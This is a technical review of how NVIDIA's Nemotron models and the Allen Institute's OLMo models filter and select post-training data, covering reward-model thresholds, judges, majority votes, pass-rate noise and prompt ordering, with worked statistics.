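NVIDIA doesn't report its threshold, so readers can't tell how much the filter changed the mix. A low threshold barely changes it, while a high one removes most of the hard prompts. If the gap between real and synthetic prompts carried over to the dialogues, the filter also removed a larger share of the real ones, which NVIDIA had added to make the data more like what users actually ask.

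NVIDIA generated the dialogues with greedy sampling, which always takes the most likely next token, so each model gave only one answer to each prompt. When that answer scored too low, the filter removed the prompt too, unless a different model had also answered it. Choosing the best of several answers would have kept every prompt.

### A yes-or-no judge for evolved code problems

For code, NVIDIA used a model judge instead. Its method, which Majumdar, Noroozi and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic Instruct*, describe in detail, starts from a few hundred seed problems and grows them:

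1. A model writes new problems, either by imitating several existing ones ("crossover") or by making one harder ("mutation").
2. A model writes a solution to each problem.
3. A parser rejects any solution that isn't valid code.
4. A model judge reads the problem and solution and answers yes or no.
5. Problems that pass join the pool, where they can inspire new ones.

The judge is instructed to assess whether the code would run without errors, seems to answer the question, and is elegant. It must reason in fewer than 30 words before deciding. Missing libraries and other dependencies make the code difficult to run, so the pipeline never runs it, and a solution with a subtle bug can pass.

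Mutation is meant to make a problem slightly harder, for example by adding constraints, requiring more reasoning steps or including a wrong solution to mislead the solver, but nothing measures whether it does. Solutions to harder problems will probably fail the judge more often, and this effect compounds over repeated mutations. Suppose a problem goes through three mutations and its versions pass 90%, 70% and 50% of the time. Only 32% of such chains would pass all three times, so the pool would drift back towards easier problems.

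The Nemotron-4 team kept about 800,000 code examples "after extensive de-duplication and filtering" but did not report how many it started with. Majumdar and colleagues generated a separate dataset of over 7.5 million examples for their paper.

Their ablations don't include a run without the judge. Using 4 million examples to train Llama 3.1 8B, they got an average score of 66.8 on four coding benchmarks with crossover alone, 66.6 with mutation alone and 68.0 with both. They also compared models for generating the data, and the gain from a larger one depended on the model being trained. Replacing Mixtral 8x7B with Mixtral 8x22B raised Llama 3.1 8B from 56.5 to 64.8 but Qwen 2.5 7B only from 70.8 to 71.2. Since the same model wrote the problems, solved them and judged them, this experiment can't show how much a better judge helped.

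### Choosing preference pairs

To build preference pairs, NVIDIA had several intermediate models answer each prompt. When a program could check the answers, as with maths problems and verifiable instructions, NVIDIA used a correct answer as the chosen response and an incorrect one as the rejected response.

For the other prompts, NVIDIA first used a model judge, which compared each pair of answers twice with the order swapped. A pair counted only if both verdicts agreed. NVIDIA later switched to the reward model because it scored 0.87 on Chat-Hard, while the judge scored 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. NVIDIA doesn't name the judge, but it was weak compared with some versions of GPT-4, which scored about 0.75 on the same category. NVIDIA doesn't report whether an assistant trained on the reward model's labels turned out better.

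The reward model also filtered pairs by the quality of the chosen answer. This might seem unnecessary, since DPO can learn from any pair in which one answer is better than the other. But NVIDIA noticed that DPO was making even high-quality chosen answers less likely, so it added an SFT term to the loss:

L = L_DPO − λ log π(y_c|x)

The extra loss term teaches the model to imitate the chosen answer, so a mediocre answer that beat a terrible one would be a bad example. When there was no ground truth to check answers against, NVIDIA therefore kept only pairs whose chosen answer was high-quality. This left 160,000 pairs. NVIDIA doesn't report the quality cutoff.

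NVIDIA then trained on 300,000 pairs with its own method, reward-aware preference optimization (RPO). It describes the quality filter at this stage only as "less harsh", and it gave the SFT term a small weight so that mediocre chosen answers would do less harm. RPO uses the gap between the two answers' rewards as a training target. With a gap of 0.5, the model should prefer the chosen answer with a probability of 62%, and with a gap of 3, 95%. DPO pushes towards certainty in both cases. Errors in the reward model's scores therefore affect the size of the training signal in RPO, as well as which pairs stay in the data.

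### What the stage-by-stage results measure

NVIDIA tested the model after every stage of post-training. RPO ran three times, each time starting from the previous result.

| Benchmark | Code SFT | General SFT | DPO | RPO 1 | RPO 2 | RPO 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (chat, out of 10) | 6.79 | 7.99 | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.31 | 8.22 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 72.2 | 78.3 | 78.4 | 78.5 | 78.6 | 78.7 |
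| GSM8K (school maths) | 77.6 | 87.9 | 88.5 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
| HumanEval (Python) | 70.7 | 66.5 | 67.1 | 70.7 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
| IFEval (verifiable instructions) | 46.4 | 61.4 | 61.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 79.9 |

General SFT raised the MT-Bench score by 1.2 points, but that is the effect of training on 200,000 more examples of many kinds, and the reward-model filter is only one part of that stage. Measuring the filter's contribution would require a second General SFT run, starting from the same Code SFT model, on 200,000 unfiltered examples.

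Comparing DPO with the first round of RPO doesn't isolate the filter's effect either. IFEval rose by 16.5 points after NVIDIA loosened the filter, but NVIDIA also changed the loss, nearly doubled the number of pairs and started from a better model. The gain therefore doesn't show that the DPO filter was too strict. HumanEval fell by 2.4 points in the second round of RPO and rose by 4.9 in the third, so a two-point effect from the filter would be hard to detect from single runs.

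### The closest thing to a test

None of NVIDIA's runs omits the threshold or filters the dialogues with a different scorer. The closest experiment is in *HelpSteer2*, where Wang, Dong and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B on the same data with and without the reward model's ratings. They used the ratings as labels instead of a filter. In this method, called SteerLM, each training example includes its five ratings, so the model learns what both poor and good answers look like. When users talk to the model, its input includes a request for high ratings.

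| Training data | Reward-model ratings | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant | No | 6.75 | 13.9 | 9.8 |
| Open Assistant | Yes | 7.44 | 20.9 | 19.2 |
| Daring Anteater | No | 7.96 | 32.9 | 39.6 |
| Daring Anteater | Yes | 8.17 | 31.1 | 39.3 |

A model scores all three benchmarks. The ratings helped a lot with Open Assistant, whose crowdsourced answers vary widely in quality. With Daring Anteater, they raised the MT-Bench score by 0.21 and lowered the other two slightly, within the margin of error. About 93% of Daring Anteater is synthetic, written by Mixtral and an earlier version of Nemotron-4 340B, so it is much more like the data NVIDIA filtered for Nemotron-4 than Open Assistant is. If filtering works like labelling, NVIDIA's threshold probably made little difference, because few of the dialogues were bad. This is only a guess, because removing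 an example may not have the same effect as labelling it.

In the same experiments, Wang, Dong and colleagues got better answers when they asked the model for a complexity and verbosity of 2 rather than 4, though they don't give scores for the comparison. This fits poorly with the RewardBench weights, under which the score keeps rising as language gets more complex.

NVIDIA released the reward model, the HelpSteer2 ratings and the prompts it used to generate data, so other developers can run the missing test on a smaller model.

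## Llama-Nemotron and Nemotron 3: correctness checks and pass rates

In 2025 NVIDIA turned to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) covers three, all built from Meta's Llama 3 models: LN-Nano (8 billion parameters), LN-Super (49 billion) and LN-Ultra (253 billion). Their synthetic SFT data had 33 million examples, 99.6% of them in maths, code or science. Because a program or a model can check the answers to many questions in these subjects, NVIDIA relied much less on reward models, such as the five-attribute one it had used for Nemotron-4, to decide which examples to keep.

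NVIDIA next released Nemotron 3 Nano (32 billion parameters) in December 2025, Super (120 billion) in March 2026 and Ultra (550 billion) in June 2026. It scaled up reinforcement learning for these models, and for Nano and Super it used pass rates to choose and order the prompts.

### Checking answers for Llama-Nemotron

| Subject | Share of SFT examples | How NVIDIA selected the reasoning answers |
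|---|---|---|
| Maths | 66.8% | The final answer must match the reference, or the most common answer if there is no reference |
| Code | 30.6% | The answer must contain reasoning, followed by code with valid syntax |
| Science | 2.1% | The most common answer stands in for a missing reference |
| Chat | 0.1% | A reward model picks the best of several answers |

Instruction following and safety make up the rest. NVIDIA doesn't report what share of answers any of these checks removed.

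The maths problems came from the forums of Art of Problem Solving, a competition maths site. NVIDIA left out the middle-school forum because early experiments showed that its problems were too easy to help, but it gives no scores from those experiments. A language model extracted the problems and final answers from the posts. NVIDIA dropped proofs, multiple-choice questions and yes-or-no questions without explaining why, but a proof has no final answer to compare, and a model can get the other two kinds right by guessing.

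DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, then wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and a smaller maths model wrote 64 without long reasoning. NVIDIA used another language model to judge whether each solution's answer was equivalent to the expected one, and removed the solutions that didn't match.

The majority vote is the weakest of these checks, because the most common answer can be wrong. Suppose that 5 of the 16 solutions to a problem are correct, 7 give the same wrong answer and 4 each give a different wrong answer. The vote then picks the wrong answer shared by the 7 as the reference, and the filter deletes the 5 correct solutions and keeps those 7. This will happen mostly on hard problems, since the correct answer usually wins the vote on easy ones.

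Even if every reference answer is correct, keeping every correct solution gives easy problems more weight, the same risk as in Llama 3's maths data. NVIDIA doesn't mention a limit on the number of solutions per problem.

For code, NVIDIA collected 28,904 competition problems and kept about 488,000 Python solutions. It checked the solutions' syntax but doesn't describe running them against tests, so many may be wrong. In one experiment, scores kept rising as NVIDIA grew the code data from 25,000 to 736,000 examples. The largest gains came from generating solutions to harder problems first. These results support adding more data and favouring hard problems, but NVIDIA reports no comparison of training on tested and untested solutions.

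Earlier work had found that rejection fine-tuning, a selection method that usually means training a model on its own successful answers, improved reasoning models. NVIDIA saw no gains from it in its own experiments and left it out, but gives no figures.

### A different check for each kind of task

For the Nemotron 3 models, NVIDIA added data for many more tasks, especially those where the model acts as an agent and uses tools over many steps. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describe separate checks for most of these tasks.

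| SFT data | Check | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs (Nano) | A compiler accepts the proof, then further filtering | 300,000 examples from 920,000 verified proofs |
| Instruction following (Nano) | Every turn passes a program, then a judge removes superficial compliance | Not reported |
| Code for NVIDIA's graphics chips (Nano) | The code compiles and gives the same numbers as a reference program | 21,000 pairs |
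| Code for the same chips (Super) | Several candidates run, and the fastest correct one stays | 100,000 examples, including other kinds of task |
| Command-line tasks (Super) | A judge removes tasks that need an existing codebase | About 15,000 of 20,000 |
| Questions on long documents (Super) | Majority vote among 8 answers | One answer per question |
| Financial questions (Super) | A judge picks the best of 5 answers, and a second model removes incomplete ones | 366,243 examples |
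| Database queries (Super) | Syntax checks and five judges | 96,500 examples from a larger, unreported number |

The proofs get the strictest check. They are written in Lean, a language whose compiler verifies every step, so a proof with faulty reasoning fails even if its conclusion is correct. But the compiler can't tell whether the formal statement matches the original theorem, so NVIDIA also translated statements back into natural language and compared their meaning. NVIDIA doesn't explain why it then removed about two-thirds of the verified proofs. Some may have been duplicates, since it made up to four attempts at each statement.

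For long documents, NVIDIA kept the answer with the shortest reasoning among those that agreed with the majority. This rule favours short reasoning, whereas reward models tend to favour long answers. It may also select answers that skipped a step and matched the majority by luck.

All of Nano's SFT data also went through a shared filter that removed malformed examples, reasoning that repeated the same phrases, and answers with signs of nationalistic or party-political bias, such as the phrase "our nation". NVIDIA calls repetition a strong indicator of low-quality reasoning. The filter could remove more answers to hard problems, because longer reasoning has more chances to repeat itself, but NVIDIA doesn't report how many examples the filter removed.

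Chat answers still needed a model to score them. During reinforcement learning for Nano, a generative reward model compared two answers at a time, reasoned about their strengths and weaknesses, and gave each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5. Comparing every pair of the 16 answers to a prompt would have taken 120 comparisons, so NVIDIA arranged the answers in a ring and compared only neighbours, which took 16.

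The chains of thought then grew longer, even though the reward model was given only the final answers. In response, NVIDIA added a bonus for shorter text within each group of 16. Between otherwise equal answers, the one with the shortest reasoning and reply could score a full point higher than the one with the longest, plus another point if its helpfulness score was also near the top. NVIDIA reported that verbosity fell by 30% without a loss of accuracy.

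### Conversations that sometimes succeed

NVIDIA used pass rates to select customer-service conversations for Super's SFT data. For each scenario, models played the customer, the agent and the environment 16 times, and a judge rated the outcome and the process. NVIDIA dropped every scenario in which all 16 attempts succeeded or all 16 failed, and kept the successful conversations from the rest. This left 279,116 conversations in 838 domains, compared with 15,588 in 5 domains for Nano.

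Dropping the all-failure scenarios changes nothing, since they have no successful conversations to keep. Dropping scenarios with 16 successes in a row removes easy ones, though which ones it removes depends partly on chance. A scenario with a 90% success rate has a 19% chance of 16 straight successes. That chance rises to 44% at a 95% success rate and 85% at 99%.

This partly offsets the tendency of success filters to favour easy prompts, but a scenario with 15 successes can contribute 15 conversations, while one with 16 contributes none. NVIDIA doesn't report a run that kept the easy scenarios.

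NVIDIA found that averaging the loss over all tokens made Super markedly worse at tasks with a long input and a short output. It therefore added a second training stage that averaged the loss over conversations, so that long outputs no longer dominated it.

### Dropping prompts the model already solves

In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, so NVIDIA scored the prompts.

| | Llama-Nemotron (LN-Ultra) | Nemotron 3 Nano | Nemotron 3 Super |
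|---|---|---|---|
| Model that answered the prompts | LN-Super | Nano after SFT | Super after SFT |
| Answers per prompt | 8 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Prompts dropped | Pass rate of 0.75 or higher | Pass rate of 100% | "Consistently" correct |
| Order of training | Easy to hard | Easy to hard, with new pass rates once progress stalled | Sorted by difficulty |
| Comparison run | With and without the ordering | Ordering against random sampling | Not reported |

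All three pipelines removed only easy prompts. Their reports describe no rule for prompts with a pass rate of zero, so those with wrong reference answers would have stayed in the pool along with the very hard ones. The Allen Institute also filtered prompts by pass rate for Olmo 3.

Training on a prompt is a waste if all the answers get the same reward, but a cutoff of 0.75 also removes prompts that would usually get both right and wrong answers. LN-Ultra wrote 16 answers per prompt during training, and with a pass rate of 0.75, all 16 would be correct only about 1% of the time. NVIDIA says it chose the cutoff to keep the model adequately challenged. It reports no run with a higher cutoff or with none, and doesn't explain why the cutoff changed to 100% for Nano.

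### How noisy is a pass rate?

A pass rate from K answers is an estimate of the model's true chance p of solving the prompt. If the attempts are independent, its standard error is

√( p(1 − p) / K ).

For a true pass rate of p = 0.5 and K = 8 answers per prompt, the standard error of the measured pass rate is 0.18, which is larger than the 0.125 step between possible scores. To reduce it to 0.05, NVIDIA would have needed 100 answers per prompt.

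The table shows how often a prompt with a given true pass rate would be dropped. The first rule, used for LN-Ultra, drops a prompt if at least 6 of 8 answers are correct. The other two show Nano's rule if NVIDIA had sampled 8 or 16 answers.

| True pass rate | 6 or more of 8 correct | 8 of 8 correct | 16 of 16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5% | 0.1% | <0.1% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 0.4% | <0.1% |
| 0.6 | 32% | 2% | <0.1% |
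| 0.7 | 55% | 6% | 0.3% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 96% | 43% | 19% |
| 0.99 | >99.9% | 92% | 85% |

The LN-Ultra rule drops more than half of the prompts with a true pass rate of 0.7, which is below the cutoff, and keeps about a fifth of those with a rate of 0.8, which is above it. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 prompts at 0.6 and 1,000 at 0.8, the filter should keep the first group and drop the second. On average it keeps 685 of the first and 203 of the second, so 23% of the prompts it keeps should have been dropped.

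Sampling more answers per prompt makes the filter more accurate, but only slowly. Going from 8 to 64 answers with the same cutoff takes eight times the compute and lowers the chance of wrongly dropping a prompt with a true pass rate of 0.7 from 55% to about 23%.

The strictness of Nano's rule depends on the number of answers per prompt, K, as well as the 100% threshold. A prompt that the model solves 90% of the time has a 43% chance of removal with 8 answers and a 19% chance with 16. NVIDIA doesn't give K, so readers can't tell how strict the rule was.

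This noise matters less if the aim is only to make the data harder on average. Both rules remove many more easy prompts than hard ones, and individual mistakes have little effect among tens of thousands of prompts. Mistakes could matter more in small collections, such as Nano's 690 simulated office tasks.

### Hard for which model?

NVIDIA measured the difficulty of LN-Ultra's prompts with LN-Super, a model a fifth of its size. NVIDIA doesn't explain this choice, though sampling from the smaller model takes less compute. After SFT, LN-Ultra outperformed LN-Super on the reasoning benchmarks.

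| Benchmark | LN-Super after SFT | LN-Ultra after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 63.8 | 66.4 |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 63.3 | 74.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 50.0 | 60.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding problems, 2408–2502) | 40.9 | 60.6 |

Part of the coding gap comes from LN-Super's SFT, for which NVIDIA used an earlier version of the data.

Suppose LN-Ultra's odds of solving any prompt are twice LN-Super's. On these benchmarks, the odds ratio ranges from about 1.1 to 2.2. A prompt that LN-Super solves 60% of the time has odds of 1.5, so LN-Ultra's odds are 3 and it solves the prompt 75% of the time. Similarly, a cutoff of 0.75 for LN-Super corresponds to 0.86 for LN-Ultra. Even a perfectly measured pass rate would therefore have left many prompts that were easier for the model being trained than their scores suggested.

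A constant ratio is also too simple. If LN-Ultra knows more chemistry than LN-Super but is no better at geometry, a chemistry prompt and a geometry prompt with the same score differ in difficulty for LN-Ultra, and changing the cutoff can't fix that.

Nano's pipeline avoids this problem because NVIDIA measured pass rates with the same SFT checkpoint it was about to train. Those pass rates still go out of date as the model improves, so when progress levelled off, NVIDIA measured them again with the best checkpoint from reinforcement learning and reordered the prompts. For LN-Ultra, NVIDIA mentions only pass rates calculated before training.

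NVIDIA applied similar reasoning to two other kinds of data for Super. To find jailbreak prompts, which try to get a model to break its safety rules, it repeatedly rewrote attacks on an early SFT checkpoint and kept those that often worked. For long agent tasks, it used PivotRL, which trains only on the turns where the model is uncertain about what to do next. Because PivotRL selects single turns rather than whole tasks, a long task can stay in the data even if most of its turns are easy.

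### Ordering prompts from easy to hard

For both LN-Ultra and Nano, NVIDIA used the pass rates to set the mix of prompts in each batch. It described the target mix with a bell curve. In symbols, the share of prompts with pass rate q in the batch at step s is proportional to

exp( −(q − μ_s)² / 2w² )

where μ_s is the centre of the curve and w its width. The centre starts at a high pass rate and moves to a low one, in a straight line in Nano's case. NVIDIA doesn't give the width or the start and end points. With an invented width of 0.2, the target mix for LN-Ultra's prompts would look like this:

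| Correct answers out of 8 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early batch (centre at 0.5) | 1% | 5% | 14% | 25% | 30% | 25% |
| Late batch (centre at 0.125) | 25% | 30% | 25% | 14% | 5% | 1% |

If a group had too few prompts left, NVIDIA filled the gap from the groups with the most remaining, so the actual batches could differ from the target. For Nano, it also gave each domain a fixed share of every batch, so that the easy instruction-following prompts didn't all come at the start and the hard maths all at the end.

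Noise affects the order of the prompts as well as which ones are filtered out. A prompt that LN-Super solves half the time has a 14% chance of scoring 6 or more and being dropped, and the same chance of scoring 2 or less, which would place it mostly among the late, hard batches. Prompts with wrong reference answers would also end up there, because they score close to zero.

This ordering is the only part of the prompt selection that NVIDIA tested with comparison runs. For LN-Ultra, it plots training with and without the ordering and reports that the ordering stabilised training and led to higher accuracy. For Nano, it compared two runs that started from the same intermediate SFT checkpoint, used the same domain shares, and differed only in how prompts were sampled. NVIDIA reports that learning was stable across domains with the ordering, but that with random sampling the model leaned towards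 easier tasks and didn't learn the harder ones well.

One possible explanation is that a prompt the model almost never solves gives no signal until an answer is correct. Random sampling puts many such prompts in the early steps, while the ordering places them after the model has improved. NVIDIA doesn't test this explanation.

Nano's comparison is well controlled, but NVIDIA shows the results only as curves. It doesn't say how many runs each curve represents, so it's hard to tell how much of the gap would remain with a different random seed. The runs tested the order of the prompts but not the filter, which NVIDIA could have tested with one more run that kept the prompts Nano already solved.

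NVIDIA had done something similar for pretraining. After Nano's pretraining had begun, it noticed that its quality classifiers were giving high scores to some uninformative translated web pages, such as adverts. It used a language-model filter to remove about 10.6% of the tokens, and the filtered data gave slightly better results across benchmarks.

### Selection when several teachers guide the student

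Ultra went through SFT and reinforcement learning, and then through another stage, multi-teacher on-policy distillation. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes training more than ten specialised teacher models in parallel, then combining their skills in Ultra. The student writes an answer, and a teacher supplies its own probabilities for every token of it. In its usual form, this kind of training minimises

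Σ_t KL( π_S(·|x, y_<t) ‖ π_T(·|x, y_<t) )

where π_S is the student, π_T the teacher, y_<t the part of the answer written so far, and KL a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero when they are identical.

This loss needs no checker and can use wrong answers as well as correct ones. In the reinforcement learning described above, a prompt that the student always fails teaches it nothing, but here the teacher can still move it towards better tokens. A prompt on which the student already matches the teacher adds almost nothing to the loss, which partly filters out easy prompts. Difficulty is now measured by how far the student is from the teacher instead of how often the student is correct. If the teacher makes the same mistake as the student, the loss does not correct it.

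Developers still have to decide which prompts each teacher handles and how many. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), which covers a later model trained in a similar way, gives the shares for the first of two stages:

| Source of guidance | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Agent teacher | 35% |
| Reasoning teacher | 25% |
| Alignment teacher | 20% |
| Vision and tool-use teacher | 15% |
| The student's own checkpoint from before distillation | 5% |

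The item in the last row keeps the student from drifting too far from its starting point. In the second stage, NVIDIA stopped using the agent and reasoning teachers and instead used the first-stage model as the reference on their tasks.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* also filters individual tokens. Answers come from a version of the student that is one training step old. Following Ultra's recipe, the paper weights each token by its probability under the newer student divided by its probability under the older one, and ignores tokens with a weight below 0.2 or above 5. A token whose probability rose from 0.05 to 0.30 would have a weight of 6 and be ignored. This weighting corrects for the age of the answers and does not measure their quality.

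Quality scoring therefore happens earlier, during the teachers' training, since any weakness in a teacher's data can pass to the student through the teacher's token probabilities.

### What outsiders can rerun

NVIDIA released the Llama-Nemotron models, the post-training dataset, the training code, and the prompts and scripts for the maths pipeline. Outsiders could repeat the test of the easy-to-hard ordering on a smaller model, and could sample LN-Super again to measure how much the pass rates vary between sets of 8 answers. Replacing the answers that NVIDIA filtered out would take more work, because they would have to generate new ones with DeepSeek-R1.

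NVIDIA released much of the SFT and reinforcement learning data for Nemotron 3. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), the post-training software is also open source, including a collection of reinforcement learning environments that check answers.

*Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) used Nano's data to train a 4-billion-parameter model. It built its SFT mix from the public datasets by removing unusable entries and resampling the rest to match the proportions that NVIDIA reported. The mix had about 14 million examples, compared with over 18 million for Nano.

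*Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) used the released reinforcement learning mix, which has 93,244 tasks. The maths prompts were missing, and the researchers restored 22,056 of them from the original datasets. NVIDIA's description of Nano's training lists about 350,000 tasks, including 121,000 in maths. Either ordinary sampling or the removal of prompts that the SFT checkpoint always solved could explain some of that difference. If the filter removed prompts, anyone who wants to train without the filter would have to recover them from the original datasets, as these researchers did for maths.

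Nano's pass rates are harder to reproduce exactly. NVIDIA released the base and final models but doesn't list the SFT checkpoint used to measure the pass rates, so an outsider would first have to repeat the SFT. This may not matter for testing the filter, because a researcher training a different model needs that model's pass rates anyway. A researcher could measure the pass rates of a 4-billion-parameter model, then train it with and without the always-solved prompts to supply the comparison that NVIDIA left out.

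Ultra's distillation stage is harder to reproduce because NVIDIA's list of released checkpoints includes the base, final and reward models but none of the specialised teachers.

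## OLMo 2 and Olmo 3: answer checks, pairs without a judge, and prompt difficulty in reinforcement learning

The Allen Institute trains its OLMo models from scratch and publishes the data, code and checkpoints from every stage. It released OLMo 2 in 7B and 13B sizes in late 2024 and added a 32B version in March 2025. Olmo 3 followed in late 2025, in 7B and 32B sizes. Its Think models reason at length before answering, and its Instruct models answer directly.

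### OLMo 2: the Tülu 3 recipe with two more filters

For OLMo 2, Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025, *2 OLMo 2 Furious*) reused Tülu 3's post-training stages, most of its SFT data and its judge pipeline, in which GPT-4o rates several models' answers to choose the preferred one. They drew the answering models from a pool of 20 whose licences allowed this use, and added answers from development versions of OLMo 2. This produced about 367,000 preference pairs for the 7B model and 378,000 for the 13B.

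OLMo 2 isn't meant to be multilingual, so the OLMo 2 team tried removing all non-English data from the SFT mix. The average score fell by about 0.5 points. Three 7B runs with identical settings averaged 49.97, 49.74 and 49.59, so the drop is barely larger than the spread between repeated runs. The test gave no reason to delete the data, and the team kept it.

For the later SFT mix, used for the 32B model and a small 1B one, Walsh and colleagues added two filters:

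- They removed instructions that mentioned a date cutoff, the point where a model's knowledge ends. These mentions came from the models that had generated the data. They correlated with OLMo 2 inventing cutoffs for itself and opening its answers with "As an AI language model...".
- For two sets of synthetic maths questions, they sampled five answers per question and kept only the questions on which a majority agreed.

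Walsh and colleagues applied the same filters to the chosen answers in the 32B preference data. The new SFT mix had 866,138 prompts, about 8% fewer than the 939,104 in the old one, but they don't break the difference down by filter.

Majority voting removes hard questions along with wrong answers. If a majority means three of five answers and wrong answers rarely match, a question that the model gets right 90% of the time is kept 99% of the time. A question it gets right 50% of the time is kept half the time, and one it gets right 30% of the time is kept only 16% of the time.

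Walsh and colleagues didn't test either filter. They don't report a 32B model trained on the old mix, and comparing the 32B model with the 13B one wouldn't show the filters' effect, because the two also differ in size and pretraining. The case for removing date cutoffs is still fairly strong, since that filter targets a specific fault the team had seen in the model's answers. The case for majority voting depends on whether wrong maths answers would have harmed the model more than the lost hard questions would have helped it.

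For reinforcement learning, the OLMo 2 team used two public sets of maths problems, plus prompts with checkable constraints. They describe no difficulty score. When the 13B model came out worse at maths than an earlier development version, they ran two more rounds, one on each maths set.

### Olmo 3: eight filters on the SFT data

The SFT data for the 7B Think model has 2,268,468 examples. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, call their post-training data Dolci and describe filtering it roughly in this order:

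1. **Source.** They dropped data with non-commercial or unclear licences.
2. **Format.** They dropped empty answers and reasoning that broke off before the end.
3. **Accuracy.** They ran code against test cases and checked whether answers obeyed the constraints in the prompt.
4. **Identity.** They dropped mentions of other developers' models and of date cutoffs.
5. **Repetition.** They dropped answers that repeated a sentence or paragraph at least 10 times, or a phrase at least 50 times.
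6. **Language.** They dropped answers with 5% or more Chinese characters, and reasoning that reflected Chinese political values.
7. **Topic.** They labelled real chatbot conversations by topic, then removed or thinned out requests that a text model can't serve, such as image generation, and excess greetings.
8. **Contamination.** They removed examples that contained at least half of the eight-token sequences in a benchmark question.

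Ettinger and colleagues report that most of these filters removed only 0–1% of the examples in most sources. They found mass repetition in only 0.1% of the answers from QwQ-32B, Alibaba's open reasoning model, which wrote much of the data. A filter that removes one example in a thousand is hard to test by training with and without it, because the effect would probably be smaller than the noise in benchmark scores. They measured that noise by running each benchmark three times on 14 models, and the standard deviation was 0.2 points on MMLU and 1.5 on GPQA.

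Before training the 32B model, the team filtered out more answers in which the model claimed another identity and more irrelevant prompts. This removed only 0.6% of the whole mix but 8% of the WildChat examples, which are real conversations with chatbots. Ettinger and colleagues say that topic filtering improved the model's behaviour on an internal set of questions, which they judged by reading the answers, but they give no scores.

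Ettinger and colleagues also filtered data for tool use. GPT-5 rated each web-search question from 1 to 5 on whether it needed a long answer, how checkable that answer was and how much searching it took. They kept only questions rated 4 or 5 and, where a reference answer existed, dropped attempts that got it wrong. This left 6,600 attempts. They don't give the number before filtering.

The team tested whole datasets more thoroughly than filters. It trained a model on a base mix of 100,000 reasoning examples, then added up to 100,000 from one source at a time. Every added source raised the average score, from 39.2 to between 40.9 and 47.3. These gains include the effect of having more data, but the results also show where each source helps. Adding instruction-following data nearly doubled the IFEval score, from 35.7 to 70.4, but lowered the score on HumanEval+, a Python benchmark, from 35.4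 to 25.0.

### Do wrong reasoning traces hurt?

Llama 3 and Llama-Nemotron both dropped reasoning that led to a wrong answer. One member of the Olmo team has written that this often made reasoning models worse, possibly because it removes hard problems, but that removing wrong answers helped models that answer directly. In their account of post-training, Ettinger and colleagues report no run that compares training on only correct traces with training on unfiltered ones, for either kind of model.

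The claim is plausible. Olmo 3's data has up to 16 traces for many of the maths and code problems, and keeping only the correct ones would give easy problems more weight, the same risk as in Llama 3's maths data. A 10,000-token trace that ends in a wrong answer may also contain useful steps, such as setting up the problem, checking a result or abandoning a bad approach. A model can learn much less from a wrong direct answer of 50 tokens, which could explain why filtering would help models trained on direct answers and hurt those trained on long traces.

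The team's own choices only partly fit the claim. For instruction following and a large set of Python problems, it kept only the answers that passed its checks. For its largest source, 752,997 maths examples from the public OpenThoughts 3 collection, it describes only a completeness check, in which it regenerated unfinished traces and dropped those that still didn't finish. The appendix lists maths among the domains where the team checked accuracy, but doesn't name the datasets. However, a real correctness check would normally remove far more than 1% of the traces because competition maths is hard, so many wrong ones probably stayed in.

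The closest experiment replaced the OpenThoughts 3 code in the base mix with the test-checked Python examples, which lowered the average from 39.2 to 36.9. HumanEval+ fell from 35.4 to 30.5, while MBPP+, another Python benchmark, rose from 34.7 to 37.8. This is weak evidence against correctness filtering, because the two sources also contain different problems.

For direct answers, the Instruct model's SFT mix includes the two synthetic maths sets that Walsh and colleagues had filtered by majority vote for OLMo 2, with 149,958 examples from one and 49,980 from the other. These counts are so close to 150,000 and 50,000 that the team probably went back to the unfiltered versions. If so, it dropped the filter, perhaps only for convenience, on exactly the kind of data where filtering is supposed to help.

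A proper test would need at least three models: one trained on all the traces, one on only the correct traces, and one on the correct traces with every problem given equal weight. If the third model matched the first, the shift toward easier problems would explain the harm from filtering. The Allen Institute has published the filter scripts and the data, so others could run this test on 7B models.

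### Delta learning: two weak answers make a useful pair

Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 relied on a strong judge to build preference pairs. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) builds them without a judge. For each prompt, it takes the chosen answer from one model and the rejected answer from a smaller model of the same family, without checking which is better. The larger model's answers are better on average, though they will be worse on some prompts.

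They claim that DPO learns from the difference between the two answers, the delta, so neither answer has to be as good as what the model being trained can already write. In one experiment, they trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on pairs written entirely by weaker models. SFT on the chosen answers lowered its average score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it from 63.9 to 64.5.

They made the mechanism easier to see with the deliberately silly goal of maximising the number of bold section headings. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct wrote 5.9 per answer before training.

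| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

SFT moved the model towards writing three headings, fewer than it wrote before. DPO trained it to write more headings, and it went far beyond anything in the data, turning nearly every word into a heading. The experiment shows a danger of DPO, which will exaggerate any consistent difference between the chosen and rejected answers, whether or not that difference is wanted.

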